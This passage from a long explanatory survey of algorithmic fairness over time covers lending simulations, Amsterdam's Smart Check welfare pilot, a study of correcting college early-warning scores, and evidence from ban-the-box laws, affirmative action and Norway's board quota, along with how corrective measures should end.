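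The researchers compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that accounts for this reaction. The ordinary lender nearly always ended up approving almost everyone, and earned about a seventh of the highest profit. The table shows the other version, which could be trained for equal opportunity or for equal average wealth. The researchers pursued each goal in three ways: penalising the gap between the groups, raising the worse-off group's result, or raising the sum of the two groups' results.

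| Lender's aim besides profit | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth gain for each 1 gained by women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Equal opportunity, penalise the gap | 7.4 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
| Equal opportunity, raise the lower rate | 6.7 | 208 | 1.2 |
| Equal opportunity, raise the sum | 6.8 | 535 | 1.8 |
| Wealth, penalise the gap | 4.9 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Wealth, raise the lower average | 1.3 | 3,082 | 0.10 |
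| Wealth, raise the sum | 4.7 | 1,956 | 0.14 |

Penalising the wealth gap almost closed it and kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit, and nearly everyone got a loan at some point. Under the three equal opportunity aims, between 15% and 26% of each group never got one.

Equal opportunity did so little because it covers only people who apply. If 400 of 1,000 creditworthy men and 100 of 1,000 creditworthy women apply, a lender that approves 80% of each group's applicants satisfies equal opportunity, but only 32% of all the creditworthy men and 8% of all the creditworthy women get loans. In the simulation, the lender that penalised the gap in approvals soon had almost no gap, and from then on the penalty hardly affected its decisions. Men filed four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who got a loan in each period fell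 to 1.8%.

The researchers recommend penalising the wealth gap, and the table supports that aim much better than it supports equality of outcome in general. The other two wealth aims left bigger gaps than maximising profit alone, because women's wealth grew seven to ten times as fast as men's. The equal opportunity aim that raised the lower rate came fairly close to equal wealth on average, but its results varied enormously across the ten runs.

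The simulator may also overstate the benefit of lending to nearly everyone, because in it a loan can never hurt the borrower. In Liu and colleagues' model, where defaults lower credit scores, lending so widely could do a lot of damage. The simulator assumes that wealthier groups apply more often. If people applied more when they were short of money, equal opportunity might do more to narrow the gap.

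### Training without the missing outcomes

Most methods for training a lending system under an equal opportunity constraint assume that we know which refused applicants would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues' 2026 work on selective labels introduced SELLF, a training method that does not make this assumption.

SELLF predicts whether refused applicants would have repaid, and uses those predictions to estimate the gap between groups. It penalises the lender if the estimated gap exceeds half the permitted gap, leaving the other half as a margin for wrong predictions. It also discourages the lender from refusing kinds of applicants it has rarely accepted, so the lender approves more people whose prospects are uncertain because there is little evidence about them.

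In a simulated lending market, the permitted gap was five percentage points and each lender started with 1,000 units of money.

| Lender | Average equal opportunity gap | Average funds |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | 38 points | 1,625 |
| Three existing methods that check accepted applicants only | 30 to 41 points | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| A fairness method given every outcome | 5 points | 1,157 |
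| SELLF | 3 points | 1,246 |

The existing methods were hardly fairer than the lender that ignored fairness, because a gap measured among accepted applicants is always zero. SELLF met the limit, but its average gain was 246 units instead of 625, about 60% less.

The other two simulations show how much depends on the set-up. In one, a school chose students for an exam course with the aim of making both groups equally likely to pass. No method got the gap below five points, even with every outcome known, because the students' starting positions mattered more than the school's choices. In the other, a court gained 0.1 units for releasing a defendant who did not reoffend and lost 0.9 for releasing one who did. No method made a net gain, and a court in this model can avoid any loss by releasing nobody. Adding a fairness limit to such a reward can make detention more equal, but the reward gives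 no weight to a defendant's freedom.

### Does fairness cost less in the long run?

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, measure the share of its best possible return that a decision-maker gives up in order to be fair:

price of fairness = 1 − (best return with the fairness rule)/(best return without it)

They take the worst case over all possible populations. Their fairness rule limits the gap between two groups' average scores after the decisions take effect.

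In a single round, the fairness rule can cost the bank close to 100% of its profit, even if the groups are almost identical. Suppose each group has 1,000 members, and lending to anyone except ten people in group a would be unprofitable and harm the borrower. Lending to those ten raises group a's average, which widens the small gap between the groups. If the rule does not allow the gap to grow, and the bank won't make harmful loans to bring group a's average back down, the bank has to refuse its only profitable customers.

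Jabbari and Wang show that the price of fairness can fall close to zero over many rounds. The bank keeps lending to people whose scores a loan is expected to raise, even where it loses money at first. Their scores climb towards the top of the scale, the gap narrows, and the bank profits from them in every later round. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than a policy of maximising immediate profit. It also earned more than two policies that limited the gap in every round.

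The theorem is less encouraging than the simulation. In its main version, nobody in whom the bank invests may have a chance of default above

β/(N × x_max)

where β reflects group a's initial advantage, x_max is the top score and N is a large number. If β is 10 on a 100-point scale and N is 10, the limit is 1%. A bank loses money on such safe borrowers only if a default costs it more than 99 times what it earns on a repaid loan. The proof therefore says little about applicants with a 70% chance of repaying, for whom patience would matter most. It also promises a low price only for fairness rules that tolerate a gap of at least β. A second version drops the limit on defaults, but in that version each person borrows many times before the score changes.

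Wu, Abebe, Hardt and Stoica have studied the same tension in welfare policy and, according to Jabbari and Wang, identify conditions under which Rawlsian policies outperform utilitarian ones in the long run. To see how helping the worst-off first could produce more total welfare, suppose a programme can help one household this year. Helping a better-off household would add $300 to its income. Helping a poorer household would add only $200, but it would also prevent an eviction that would cost that household $500 next year. Helping the better-off household produces more this year, but helping the poorer one is worth $700 over two years. A utilitarian who looked two years ahead would also help the poorer household, so the advantage in this example comes from the longer horizon rather than the Rawlsian principle.

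### Where would the transition rules come from?

All these lending simulations, like the earlier ones, relied on researchers' assumptions about how decisions change people, even when they used real credit scores or incomes. The COMPAS experiment suggests that a system trained on wrong assumptions can be wrong with high confidence for a long time.

A bank could try to learn the effects by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. This works well in games, where a program can play millions of rounds and a bad move harms no one. Gohar and colleagues think reinforcement learning is often unsuitable for real decisions because it needs so much data. It would also mean experimenting on people, since the program has to make some decisions that look worse in order to learn what happens. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) describes an earlier method that begins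 by deploying random models to see how the population reacts. A random model could give some borrowers loans they can't afford and wrongly refuse others.

Eutopia rules out live trials. It argues that to measure long-term harm to a protected group, a lender would have to use rules that it expects to fail, which would be unethical and incompatible with fair-lending regulations. This objection seems too strong for small trials. A lender could approve a random few of the applicants just below its threshold, at modest risk to them and to itself. But a small trial would not show how a whole group responds when a lender becomes known for accepting or refusing its members, and that response drives the results in Eutopia.

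Rateike and colleagues point out that frequent retraining can make decisions look arbitrary and undermine trust, because two people with the same record may get different decisions if one applied after an update. A fixed decision rule avoids this, but it stops being reliable if a recession or a new law changes the transition rule.

Better records of past decisions would help. Most credit datasets are snapshots taken under a single acceptance rule, so they cannot show how people respond to a different one. To estimate a transition rule for lending, researchers would need:

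- records of the same people over several years, including those whom lenders refused and those who stopped applying
- each person's group, score and decision at every application, and the rule in force at the time
- the outcome of each loan, with later credit and wealth data from a source other than the lender
- changes in the rule that had nothing to do with applicants' prospects

The last item would allow researchers to separate the effect of a refusal from the reasons for it. Suppose refused applicants' scores fall by 20 points over the next year. Some of them may already have been in financial trouble, so the refusal may have caused only part of the fall. If a lender lowers its threshold from 620 to 600, researchers can compare people who scored 610 before the change with people who scored 610 after it. A second lender that kept its threshold at 620 would show how much of the difference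 came from the wider economy. How much a refusal lowers scores can determine whether demographic parity or profit maximisation is better for a disadvantaged group, so estimating it could change which rule a bank ought to use.

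## What happened when fairness measures were tried in practice?

In 2023 the city of Amsterdam tested a fairness correction on real welfare applicants. Its algorithm, Smart Check, predicted which applications contained errors serious enough to investigate. The city gave its code and test results to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which examined them with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

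Welfare investigations in Amsterdam can be hard on applicants, because officials can demand bank records, summon people to city hall and visit their homes. Officials find nothing wrong in more than half of their investigations of applications, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. It also wanted to spare people from debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, as Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains. The city had reason to be careful because an earlier national system had contributed to false accusations of childcare benefit fraud against nearly 35,000 parents, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

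### How Amsterdam defined fairness

Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two problems with the training data. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The label also depended on investigators' subjective judgment.

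The choice of metric mattered a great deal. The table shows Lighthouse Reports' figures for the city's original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

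The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but Dutch applicants by the last, because a larger share of the flags Dutch applicants received were mistakes.

The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that every group should bear the same amount of that harm. Although the city did not stress this, the measure also requires outcomes only for people the model flags, so it avoids the selective labels problem that affects true and false positive rates.

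Its weakness is that it depends on the base rate. If p is the share of a group whose applications deserve investigation, then

false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate

The figures in the table imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing wrong with their applications. If the city had brought both groups' false positive shares to 13.7%, an applicant with nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged if non-Dutch, compared with 26% if Dutch. The difference would be much smaller in a population where few applications contain serious errors, because 1 − p would be close to 1 in both groups.

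### The first test and the correction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

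The city ran the same test on its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found the opposite bias. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data had made serious errors, compared with 40 of 100 Western ones. If each non-Western case with an error counts as five-sixths of a case and each Western one as one and a quarter, both groups have 50 cases with errors. Swapping the weights for the cases without errors, 40 non-Western and 60 Western, makes those count as 50 in each group too. A model trained on the weighted data no longer learns that features common among non-Western applicants predict errors merely because that group had more errors.

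The reweighted model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city told the public that the model treated groups more equally than the city's existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

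But the correction substantially widened the gap in the share of flags that were mistakes. The model had already been more likely to flag full-time parents wrongly, and this gap grew too. The city later said that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model corrected for migration background could still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in particular postcodes.

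Impossibility theorems show that several fairness metrics cannot all hold at once when base rates differ, but a model that satisfies none of them can still improve on all of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it calls such trade-offs between metrics mathematically guaranteed.

### What the live pilot showed

The pilot ran for a few months in spring and summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. A flag now had consequences, although one employee still checked each flagged application, another then investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

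The bias in Smart Check reversed. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications with real errors.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the extra investigations happened because the model had learned from data in which half of the cases deserved investigation, so its threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

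The city gives a more favourable account of the results. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is easier to check because it published the underlying counts. However, it had to rely on totals that the city calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

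The evidence on bias may be inconclusive. Suppose equal numbers of men and women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 44 women and 36 men. That is a difference of 22%, but a fair coin tossed 80 times would produce a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time. The same percentage difference would be stronger evidence of bias if there were more wrong flags. A pilot of this size can reveal a severe bias, but it is poorly suited to showing that a modest one is gone.

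Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate, which was the test the city had set itself. The team wanted about another year to refine the model. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

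Unequal treatment continued after Amsterdam stopped the project, because the city went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the reporters that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but postponed it several times.

The pilot is consistent with Kallus and Zhou's warning that a model can look fair on the people past decision-makers selected but unfair on everyone else. It does not confirm their explanation, because the applicants and the investigators' judgments may also have changed between the two tests, and chance may have played a part. The pilot also does not test any of the long-run models, because a few months of screening cannot show whether investigations discourage people from applying or whether a model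 retrained on its own flags would become more biased.

### Corrections to a system the user cannot change

Amsterdam could retrain Smart Check because its own staff had built it. Many colleges buy early warning systems that predict which students will fail to finish their programmes, so that advisers can contact them. The college usually sees only the scores and cannot change the model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what such a college can do about unfairness.

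The researchers used records of 168,550 first-semester students at a public college in Ontario, Canada, to build a replica of the kind of model the college had bought. They then applied six published correction methods without altering the replica, and measured the results on 42,138 students whose records they had set aside. The students and their outcomes were real, but the study simulated the decisions, so no adviser saw the adjusted scores.

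The model can flag a student who would have succeeded anyway, which takes up an adviser's time and may stigmatise the student, or it can miss a struggling student, who then never appears on an adviser's list. The table shows how three of the methods changed these two kinds of error for women and men.

| Correction | Successful students wrongly flagged (women, men) | Struggling students missed (women, men) |
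|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4%, 6.9% | 56.1%, 40.6% |
| Change predictions near the threshold | 5.9%, 10.6% | 49.6%, 34.1% |
| Flip predictions to equalise errors | 0.2%, 0.5% | 83.7%, 73.4% |
| Equalise the share flagged | 40.7%, 36.5% | 12.1%, 11.8% |

Flipping predictions nearly achieved equal opportunity when a prediction of success counted as the favourable decision. It cut the gap between groups in the rate of wrongly flagged students from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3. But it predicted success for almost everyone, so the model missed far more of the students who needed help. McConvey and colleagues call this fairness theatre, where the metric on the college's dashboard improves while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse.

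The last method aimed for demographic parity by flagging about half of every group. McConvey and colleagues describe it as equalising harm, but it also missed far fewer struggling students than any other method. Its main problem is the number of students each adviser would have to contact, which at a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers would be 100 in the first weeks of term. With more advisers, flagging half of every group might seem generous.

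Two other methods, one that moved a single threshold for everyone and one that recalibrated scores for each group, changed very little. None of the six clearly helped students whose gender the college recorded as unknown, a category that included non-binary students. The test data included only 42 of these students, 18 of whom succeeded, so one student could change the rate of wrong flags by more than five points.

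### Which group needs the correction?

The method that changes predictions near the threshold favours whichever group counts as disadvantaged. So does the sixth method, which uses a second model to look for biased predictions. McConvey and colleagues' versions automatically treated the smallest group as disadvantaged.

This assumption caused trouble with international students. They were fewer than domestic students, but the model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. The sixth method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised the share of them predicted to succeed to 95.6%. The share of struggling international students whom the predictions missed rose from 56% to 77%.

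The researchers then set both programs to favour the group with fewer predictions of success. The sixth method no longer changed anything, because its rules could act only on a minority. The threshold method now favoured domestic students, and the gap between the groups fell from 16.1 points to 8.6.

This second version was not clearly better for domestic students. It missed 50% of those who were struggling, compared with 38% under the original version, which flagged more domestic students, and 44% without any correction. If a flag brings useful help, domestic students did better under the original, which supposedly worked against them, but they did worse under it if a flag brings mainly stigma. McConvey and colleagues acknowledge that neither a group's size nor its rate of predicted success determines who is disadvantaged.

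The study gives strong evidence that a correction can satisfy its fairness metric and still leave the people it is meant to help worse off. Hu and Chen proved that this can happen with a different kind of classifier. The exact error rates would differ in a real vendor's system. The mistake about international students came from a default in the researchers' adaptations, so other versions of the same methods might avoid it. The study does not establish whether contact with an adviser helps a student graduate, a question that matters more than any of these errors.

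### Taking criminal records off the application form

Policies that people carry out can test some of the mechanisms in the long-run models, although they provide less evidence about algorithms. One such policy is "ban the box", which forbids employers to ask about criminal records on job application forms. Supporters expected it to help Black men in particular, because they are more likely to have a record. The danger is that employers who cannot see applicants' records will use race to guess who has one.

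Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested ban-the-box policy by sending about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the policy took effect there in 2015. The applications came in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and the researchers randomly assigned whether each man had a felony conviction.

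Employers that asked about criminal records called back 13.4% of applicants without a record and 8.2% of those with one. The next table, from J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, shows callback rates by race at employers that had to remove the question.

| | White applicants called back | Black applicants called back | Gap |
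|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 11.5% | 10.7% | 0.8 points |
| After the policy | 14.8% | 10.4% | 4.4 points |

White applicants with records gained the most. Black applicants without records lost, because they could no longer show that they had none.

In Coate and Loury's model, employers also rely on group membership when a test gives them too little information about the individual. Those employers hold accurate beliefs, but Agan and Starr conclude that the real employers exaggerated the racial difference in conviction rates. Agan and Starr also varied whether applicants had a high school diploma or a GED, an equivalency certificate. Employers trying to guess records accurately would have used the GED, which is a much stronger sign of a criminal record than race is, but it made no difference to callbacks.

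The result also limits how far employers can apply Kannan and co-authors' model. In that model, a college that withheld grades could remove the employer's reason to consider group membership, because the college had already selected its students carefully. But nobody had screened the applicants for these shop and restaurant jobs, so employers could rely more on stereotypes when they had less information.

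The experiment's main strength is that it varied race and criminal records at random, and its main weakness is that it measured callbacks for fictitious men aged 21 or 22 rather than hiring. Studies of actual employment have produced conflicting results. In *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, Doleac and Hansen compared places that adopted the policy at different times and found that it lowered the chance of being employed by 3.4 percentage points for young, low-skilled Black men and 2.3 points for Hispanic men.

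*Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* corrected errors in how that study had recorded the laws. The result stayed about the same in one national survey but was no longer significant in a second survey. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, found no systematic link between the laws and the employment of men with little education, in any racial group. They suspect that the laws are hard to enforce and that many employers were already willing to hire people with records. The evidence that the policy widened the racial gap in callbacks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reduced Black men's employment.

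A hiring algorithm might react differently to the same change. If it learned from accurate records, it would not exaggerate racial differences, and it would take the GED into account. It could also find substitutes for race, such as an address, that a manager would never think of. The experiment supports the general warning against fairness through unawareness, which is that removing one piece of information changes how a decision-maker uses the rest, but we cannot infer from it how large the effect would be for an algorithm.

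### When affirmative action ends

Coate and Loury showed in theory that a temporary hiring preference could either end a stereotype or entrench it. Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) offers a test. US federal contractors had to try to recruit minority workers, and many companies later stopped being contractors. Miller compared how their workforces changed after the rule began to apply to them and after it stopped applying.

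Five years after the rule first applied to a workplace, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the rule stopped applying. This continued growth contradicts the pessimistic version of Coate and Loury's model, in which employers drop the extra hires as soon as they can.

Miller argues that the lasting effect came partly from employers, who had invested in better ways of screening applicants and kept using them. It may not have come from workers deciding to train, as in the optimistic version. If a company changes the threshold on an algorithm's score for one group and later reverses the change, the score is the same as before. A temporary rule is more likely to have lasting effects if it leads the company to collect better information about that group.

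Companies did not become contractors at random, which is the study's main weakness. A firm that wins a federal contract may be changing in other ways that affect whom it hires. Black workers may also have moved to these workplaces from other employers, so the higher Black share there does not show that Black employment rose overall.

California's public universities stopped considering race in admissions in 1998, after voters approved a ban called Proposition 209. Zachary Bleemer's *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209* (2022) followed people who applied to the University of California between 1994 and 2002 into their thirties. Bleemer compared the change in outcomes for Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants with the change for white and Asian applicants.

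Opponents of affirmative action had argued that it harms students by placing them in universities that are too demanding. This "mismatch" hypothesis is the admissions version of Liu and colleagues' outcome curve, in which lending to more members of a group helps the group up to a point and then harms it. If admissions had gone past that point, ending affirmative action should have helped these students.

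Instead, applicants from the affected groups went to less selective colleges, and fewer of them finished degrees. The less academically prepared applicants, whom mismatch should have hurt most, had especially large declines. Annual wages between the ages of 24 and 34 were about 5% lower, mostly because Hispanic applicants earned less. Bleemer also estimated that affirmative action had benefited the students it admitted more than it had harmed the white and Asian applicants they displaced.

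California's preference was therefore probably still on the rising part of the curve, but the study does not show where the peak lies. A university place also differs from a loan, since a student who struggles can often still graduate, while a borrower who defaults is left with the debt. The comparison relies on the assumption that the groups' outcomes would otherwise have moved in parallel, although California's economy and schools were changing at the same time. For automated admissions, the study provides evidence about the effect of favouring a group, whether people or an algorithm apply the preference. It does not show whether an algorithm would choose the applicants within that group who would gain most.

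### Norway's board quota

In late 2003 Norway passed a law requiring women and men each to hold at least about 40% of the board seats at public limited companies. Many companies had objected that there were too few qualified women. Coate and Loury's model gives a reason to take that worry seriously, since employers who must meet a target may lower their standards and weaken the incentive to qualify.

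Marianne Bertrand and co-authors used national records of earnings and careers to study the quota's effects in *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?* (2019). Women who joined boards after the reform were better qualified than those who had served before it, and the pay gap between male and female board members shrank. By the measures in the data, the quota did not force companies to lower their standards for women.

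Some long-run models also predict that when some members of a group succeed, the prospects or ambitions of the rest improve. Bertrand and co-authors found little sign of this. Similarly qualified women who did not join boards saw no clear benefit. Women's enrolment in business degrees did not rise, and the earnings gap between male and female business graduates did not narrow. Young women preparing for business careers knew about the reform and expected it to help them, but it did not change their plans for marriage or children.

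This is evidence against a strong and rapid role-model effect, but weaker evidence against a slow or modest one, because the estimates were too imprecise to rule out meaningful gains in women's pay or promotion and the study covered only the first years of the reform. Board seats are few, and companies fill them one at a time through personal searches. A lender or employer that scores thousands of applicants a month changes the prospects of a much larger share of a group, so the effects on everyone else, whether good or bad, could be larger than in Norway.

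## How can a fairness goal be stated over time, and when should a measure end?

Norway's board quota is still in force more than twenty years after parliament passed it, so nobody knows whether women would keep their seats without it. Schwöbel and Remmers think a corrective measure, which treats groups differently for a time in order to remove an existing disadvantage, should eventually make itself unnecessary. They propose three steps for planning one:

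1. State the ethical goal in words, with reference to the history of the group and place concerned.
2. Choose a formal measure of that goal.
3. Model the downstream effects of each possible policy and compare them using the measure.

This makes it easier to see what people disagree about. One critic may reject the goal, another may accept it but doubt that the measure captures it, and a third may doubt only the forecast. Evidence can help settle a dispute about the forecast, but a dispute about the goal calls for moral argument.

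### Women on company boards

Schwöbel and Remmers apply the steps to European board quotas. They take three goals from a 2013 report for the European Commission: to help women compete for positions, to limit the damage that unequal family duties do to their careers, and to balance the membership of powerful bodies. The last goal seems to translate directly into demographic parity, which machine learning researchers usually apply to a single round of decisions. European quota laws instead give companies several years to comply. Schwöbel and Remmers support this approach and think parity works better as a long-term aim than as a rule for the next appointment. In a 2010 survey, 77% of Europeans wanted more women in management, but only 19% favoured legal quotas.

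The third step is harder. A quota might lead colleagues to regard women directors as less competent, whatever their qualifications. If companies appointed weaker candidates, people might also draw false conclusions about women in general. Schwöbel and Remmers consider a shortage of qualified women implausible, because 46% of EU women aged 30 to 34 had a degree in 2019, compared with 35% of men. That is weak evidence about boards, since most directors are much older and come from senior management. A more relevant finding is that women who joined Norwegian boards after the reform were better qualified than their predecessors.

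Schwöbel and Remmers then ask what would happen if the quota ended. They argue that the quota would not have achieved equality at work if companies kept parity only by applying it to every appointment. Parity should be the steady state of hiring without a quota.

Suppose women hold 40% of seats when a quota ends, a fifth of directors leave each year, and companies then give women only 20% of new seats. If s is women's share of seats this year and w is their share of new appointments, next year's share is

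s′ = 0.8 × s + 0.2 × w

Women's share of board seats falls to 36% after one year, 30% after three and 27% after five, and eventually approaches 20%. An evaluator who looked at boards after a year would see little change, although women's share of new appointments had halved immediately.

The test leads Schwöbel and Remmers to revise their first step. They now prefer the goal of helping women compete to their original goal of balanced boards, because parity would follow from it without further intervention. The new goal also adds policies to choose from, including childcare, early training and a rule that companies nominate a man and a woman for every post. Flexible hours look least promising, since they can leave women with even more of the housework.

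The test is too strict if the goal is balanced power. Bribery might return if a country repealed its bribery law, but the law still does good every year it is in force. Similarly, a quota that counteracts continuing prejudice can be worth having even if its effects would not outlast it. Such a quota would be a permanent safeguard, and a government that defended it as temporary would be giving the wrong reason.

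### Judging the whole path

Two policies can reach similar results by very different routes. In *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks argue for judging a policy by its whole trajectory, the path a society takes under it. Societies keep changing after they reach a target, and injustices along the way matter too.

Suppose companies in one country appoint 1,000 directors a year, of whom 200 are women. A quota would immediately raise the number of women appointed each year to 400. A training programme would raise it by 30 each year until women made up half of new directors. The last column shows what would happen if the programme were half as effective as expected.

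| Year | Women appointed, quota only | Women appointed, training only | Training, half as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 400 | 320 | 260 |
| 8 | 400 | 410 | 305 |
| 10 | 400 | 470 | 335 |
| 15 | 400 | 500 | 410 |
| 21 | 400 | 500 | 500 |

The quota works faster, but the training programme leads to a better end state. Over the first ten years, women get 650 fewer seats with training than with the quota, and the cumulative total under training doesn't catch up until the seventeenth year. Most of the women who lose those seats are not the ones who gain later.

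Fazelpour and his co-authors claim that a path's value is more than the sum of its value at each moment. One reason they give is that a costly step can teach people how to act better later, as a clinical trial does. But a planner can count the benefits of that knowledge in the years when they arrive, so this reason is not decisive. A more serious problem with a simple sum is that it ignores who gains and who loses.

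They also want policies to be robust, which means working under a wide range of conditions. The training programme is less robust than a well-enforced quota. If it is half as effective as expected, its total doesn't catch up with the quota's until the thirty-second year.

A quota can also lose much of its effect if some employers ignore it. Fazelpour and colleagues describe a simulation by Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton in which only some employers followed a version of demographic parity in hiring. The benefit to the disadvantaged group dropped quickly as more employers ignored the rule, so when half complied, the group could get less than half the benefit of full compliance. Other versions of the rule lost less of their benefit but divided the workforce, because disadvantaged applicants went to the compliant employers and other applicants went to the non-compliant ones.

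Planning for other people's bad behaviour also raises a moral problem. Fazelpour and colleagues imagine a hiring algorithm for a job that involves serving racist customers. If the algorithm predicts success accurately, it may rank a minority applicant below someone less qualified. An employer who follows the ranking goes along with the customers' racism, but if the employer hires the minority applicant anyway, those customers may hold back the applicant's career.

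### Paying now for a later benefit

A corrective measure imposes a loss on some people today because of a forecast. Fazelpour and colleagues offer no general rule for weighing harm to people now against benefits to people later. The political theorist Jon Elster, whose work they discuss, doubts that anyone can forecast the results of allocation policies well enough to design policies around them. He also warns that people can choose a causal model because it supports the policy they already wanted. He thinks institutions should remove known sources of bias from their procedures and accept the results.

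Fazelpour and colleagues reply that someone still has to judge results to know when to overrule a procedure, and that calling something a bias already assumes some idea of a good decision. That is fair, but it does not make the forecasts better. The evidence a forecast needs should depend on the harm it is used to justify. A man who loses a tie-break for a board seat loses one opportunity, while a borrower who gets an unaffordable loan because of demographic parity may live with the default for years, and belongs to the group the rule was supposed to help. The comparison with clinical trials is also weak, because patients choose to take part and can withdraw, while loan applicants have neither option.

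Refusing to act on forecasts also harms people. In the table, a government that waits for training to work asks today's women to give up seats for the sake of later women. The objection is therefore a reason to look for measures that do little harm to people today, and to check forecasts early. If companies appoint only 260 women in the fifth year instead of the 320 forecast, the government can change course long before the thirty-second year.

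### Targets that move

Groups and standards of merit change while a measure is in force. Schwöbel and Remmers accept that more women might become "qualified" because companies changed the qualifications. If companies stopped requiring experience as a chief executive, women's share of the eligible candidates might rise suddenly. This change could remove an arbitrary barrier or lower a useful standard, and the parity figure would be the same in either case. A long-term goal therefore needs a record of how the selection criteria changed as well as who was selected.

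The disadvantaged group can also change. The EU's board directive deals with this by protecting "the underrepresented sex", so men would get priority on a board where they were underrepresented. This works because the directive's goal is representation. It would be a poor rule for lending or student support, because the smaller group is not always worse off, as the Ontario college study found.

Schwöbel and Remmers assume that men and women would choose similar careers if both were free to choose, which they acknowledge is controversial. If the assumption is wrong, a measure that continued until women held exactly half of all seats might never end. A threshold of 40% allows for some error in the assumption.

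Distant goals also make it easy to put off action. The European Commission proposed the board directive in November 2012, but the Parliament and member states agreed on it only in June 2022, according to EU Reporter's *Gender equality* (2025). Companies then had until 30 June 2026 to reach its targets. Poland Insight's *Polish Companies Must Close Gender Gap in Boardrooms by June* reports that women held 19.9% of board seats at large Polish listed companies at the end of 2025, compared with a target of 33%. If a tenth of the seats had changed hands in the remaining six months and women had got every one of them, their share would have reached only about 28%.

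Fazelpour and colleagues propose counting the injustices that occur on the way to a goal. This gives a moral reason not to wait, but it does not set a pace, as interim targets would. If Polish companies had needed to reach 25% by 2024, regulators would have known about the problem while there was still time to fix it.

### Time limits in law

Lawmakers and judges have tried several ways to keep corrective measures temporary. Article 4(1) of the UN's 1979 convention on discrimination against women permits temporary special measures that speed up equality in practice, but requires governments to end them once opportunity and treatment are equal. It sets no number or date, so a government can nearly always argue that the goal has not yet been reached.

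In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), the US Supreme Court allowed the University of Michigan's law school to consider race in admissions, but said it expected such preferences to be unnecessary in 25 years. It supported this figure mainly by noting that 25 years had passed since it first approved the use of race in admissions, and that the number of minority applicants with high grades and test scores had grown in that time. It also recommended sunset clauses and periodic reviews.

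Twenty years later, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the court ruled against the admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, partly because they had no logical end point. It rejected every end point that the universities and their supporters proposed:

- They could stop when minority groups were meaningfully represented, but the court said that comparing admissions with a numerical benchmark was unlawful racial balancing.
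- They could stop when students gained the educational benefits of diversity without racial preferences, but the court saw no way to measure this.
- They could continue until 2028, but the court said that *Grutter* had expressed an expectation and had not granted permission until that date.
- They could review their programmes regularly, but the court said that reviews could not make an unlawful programme lawful.

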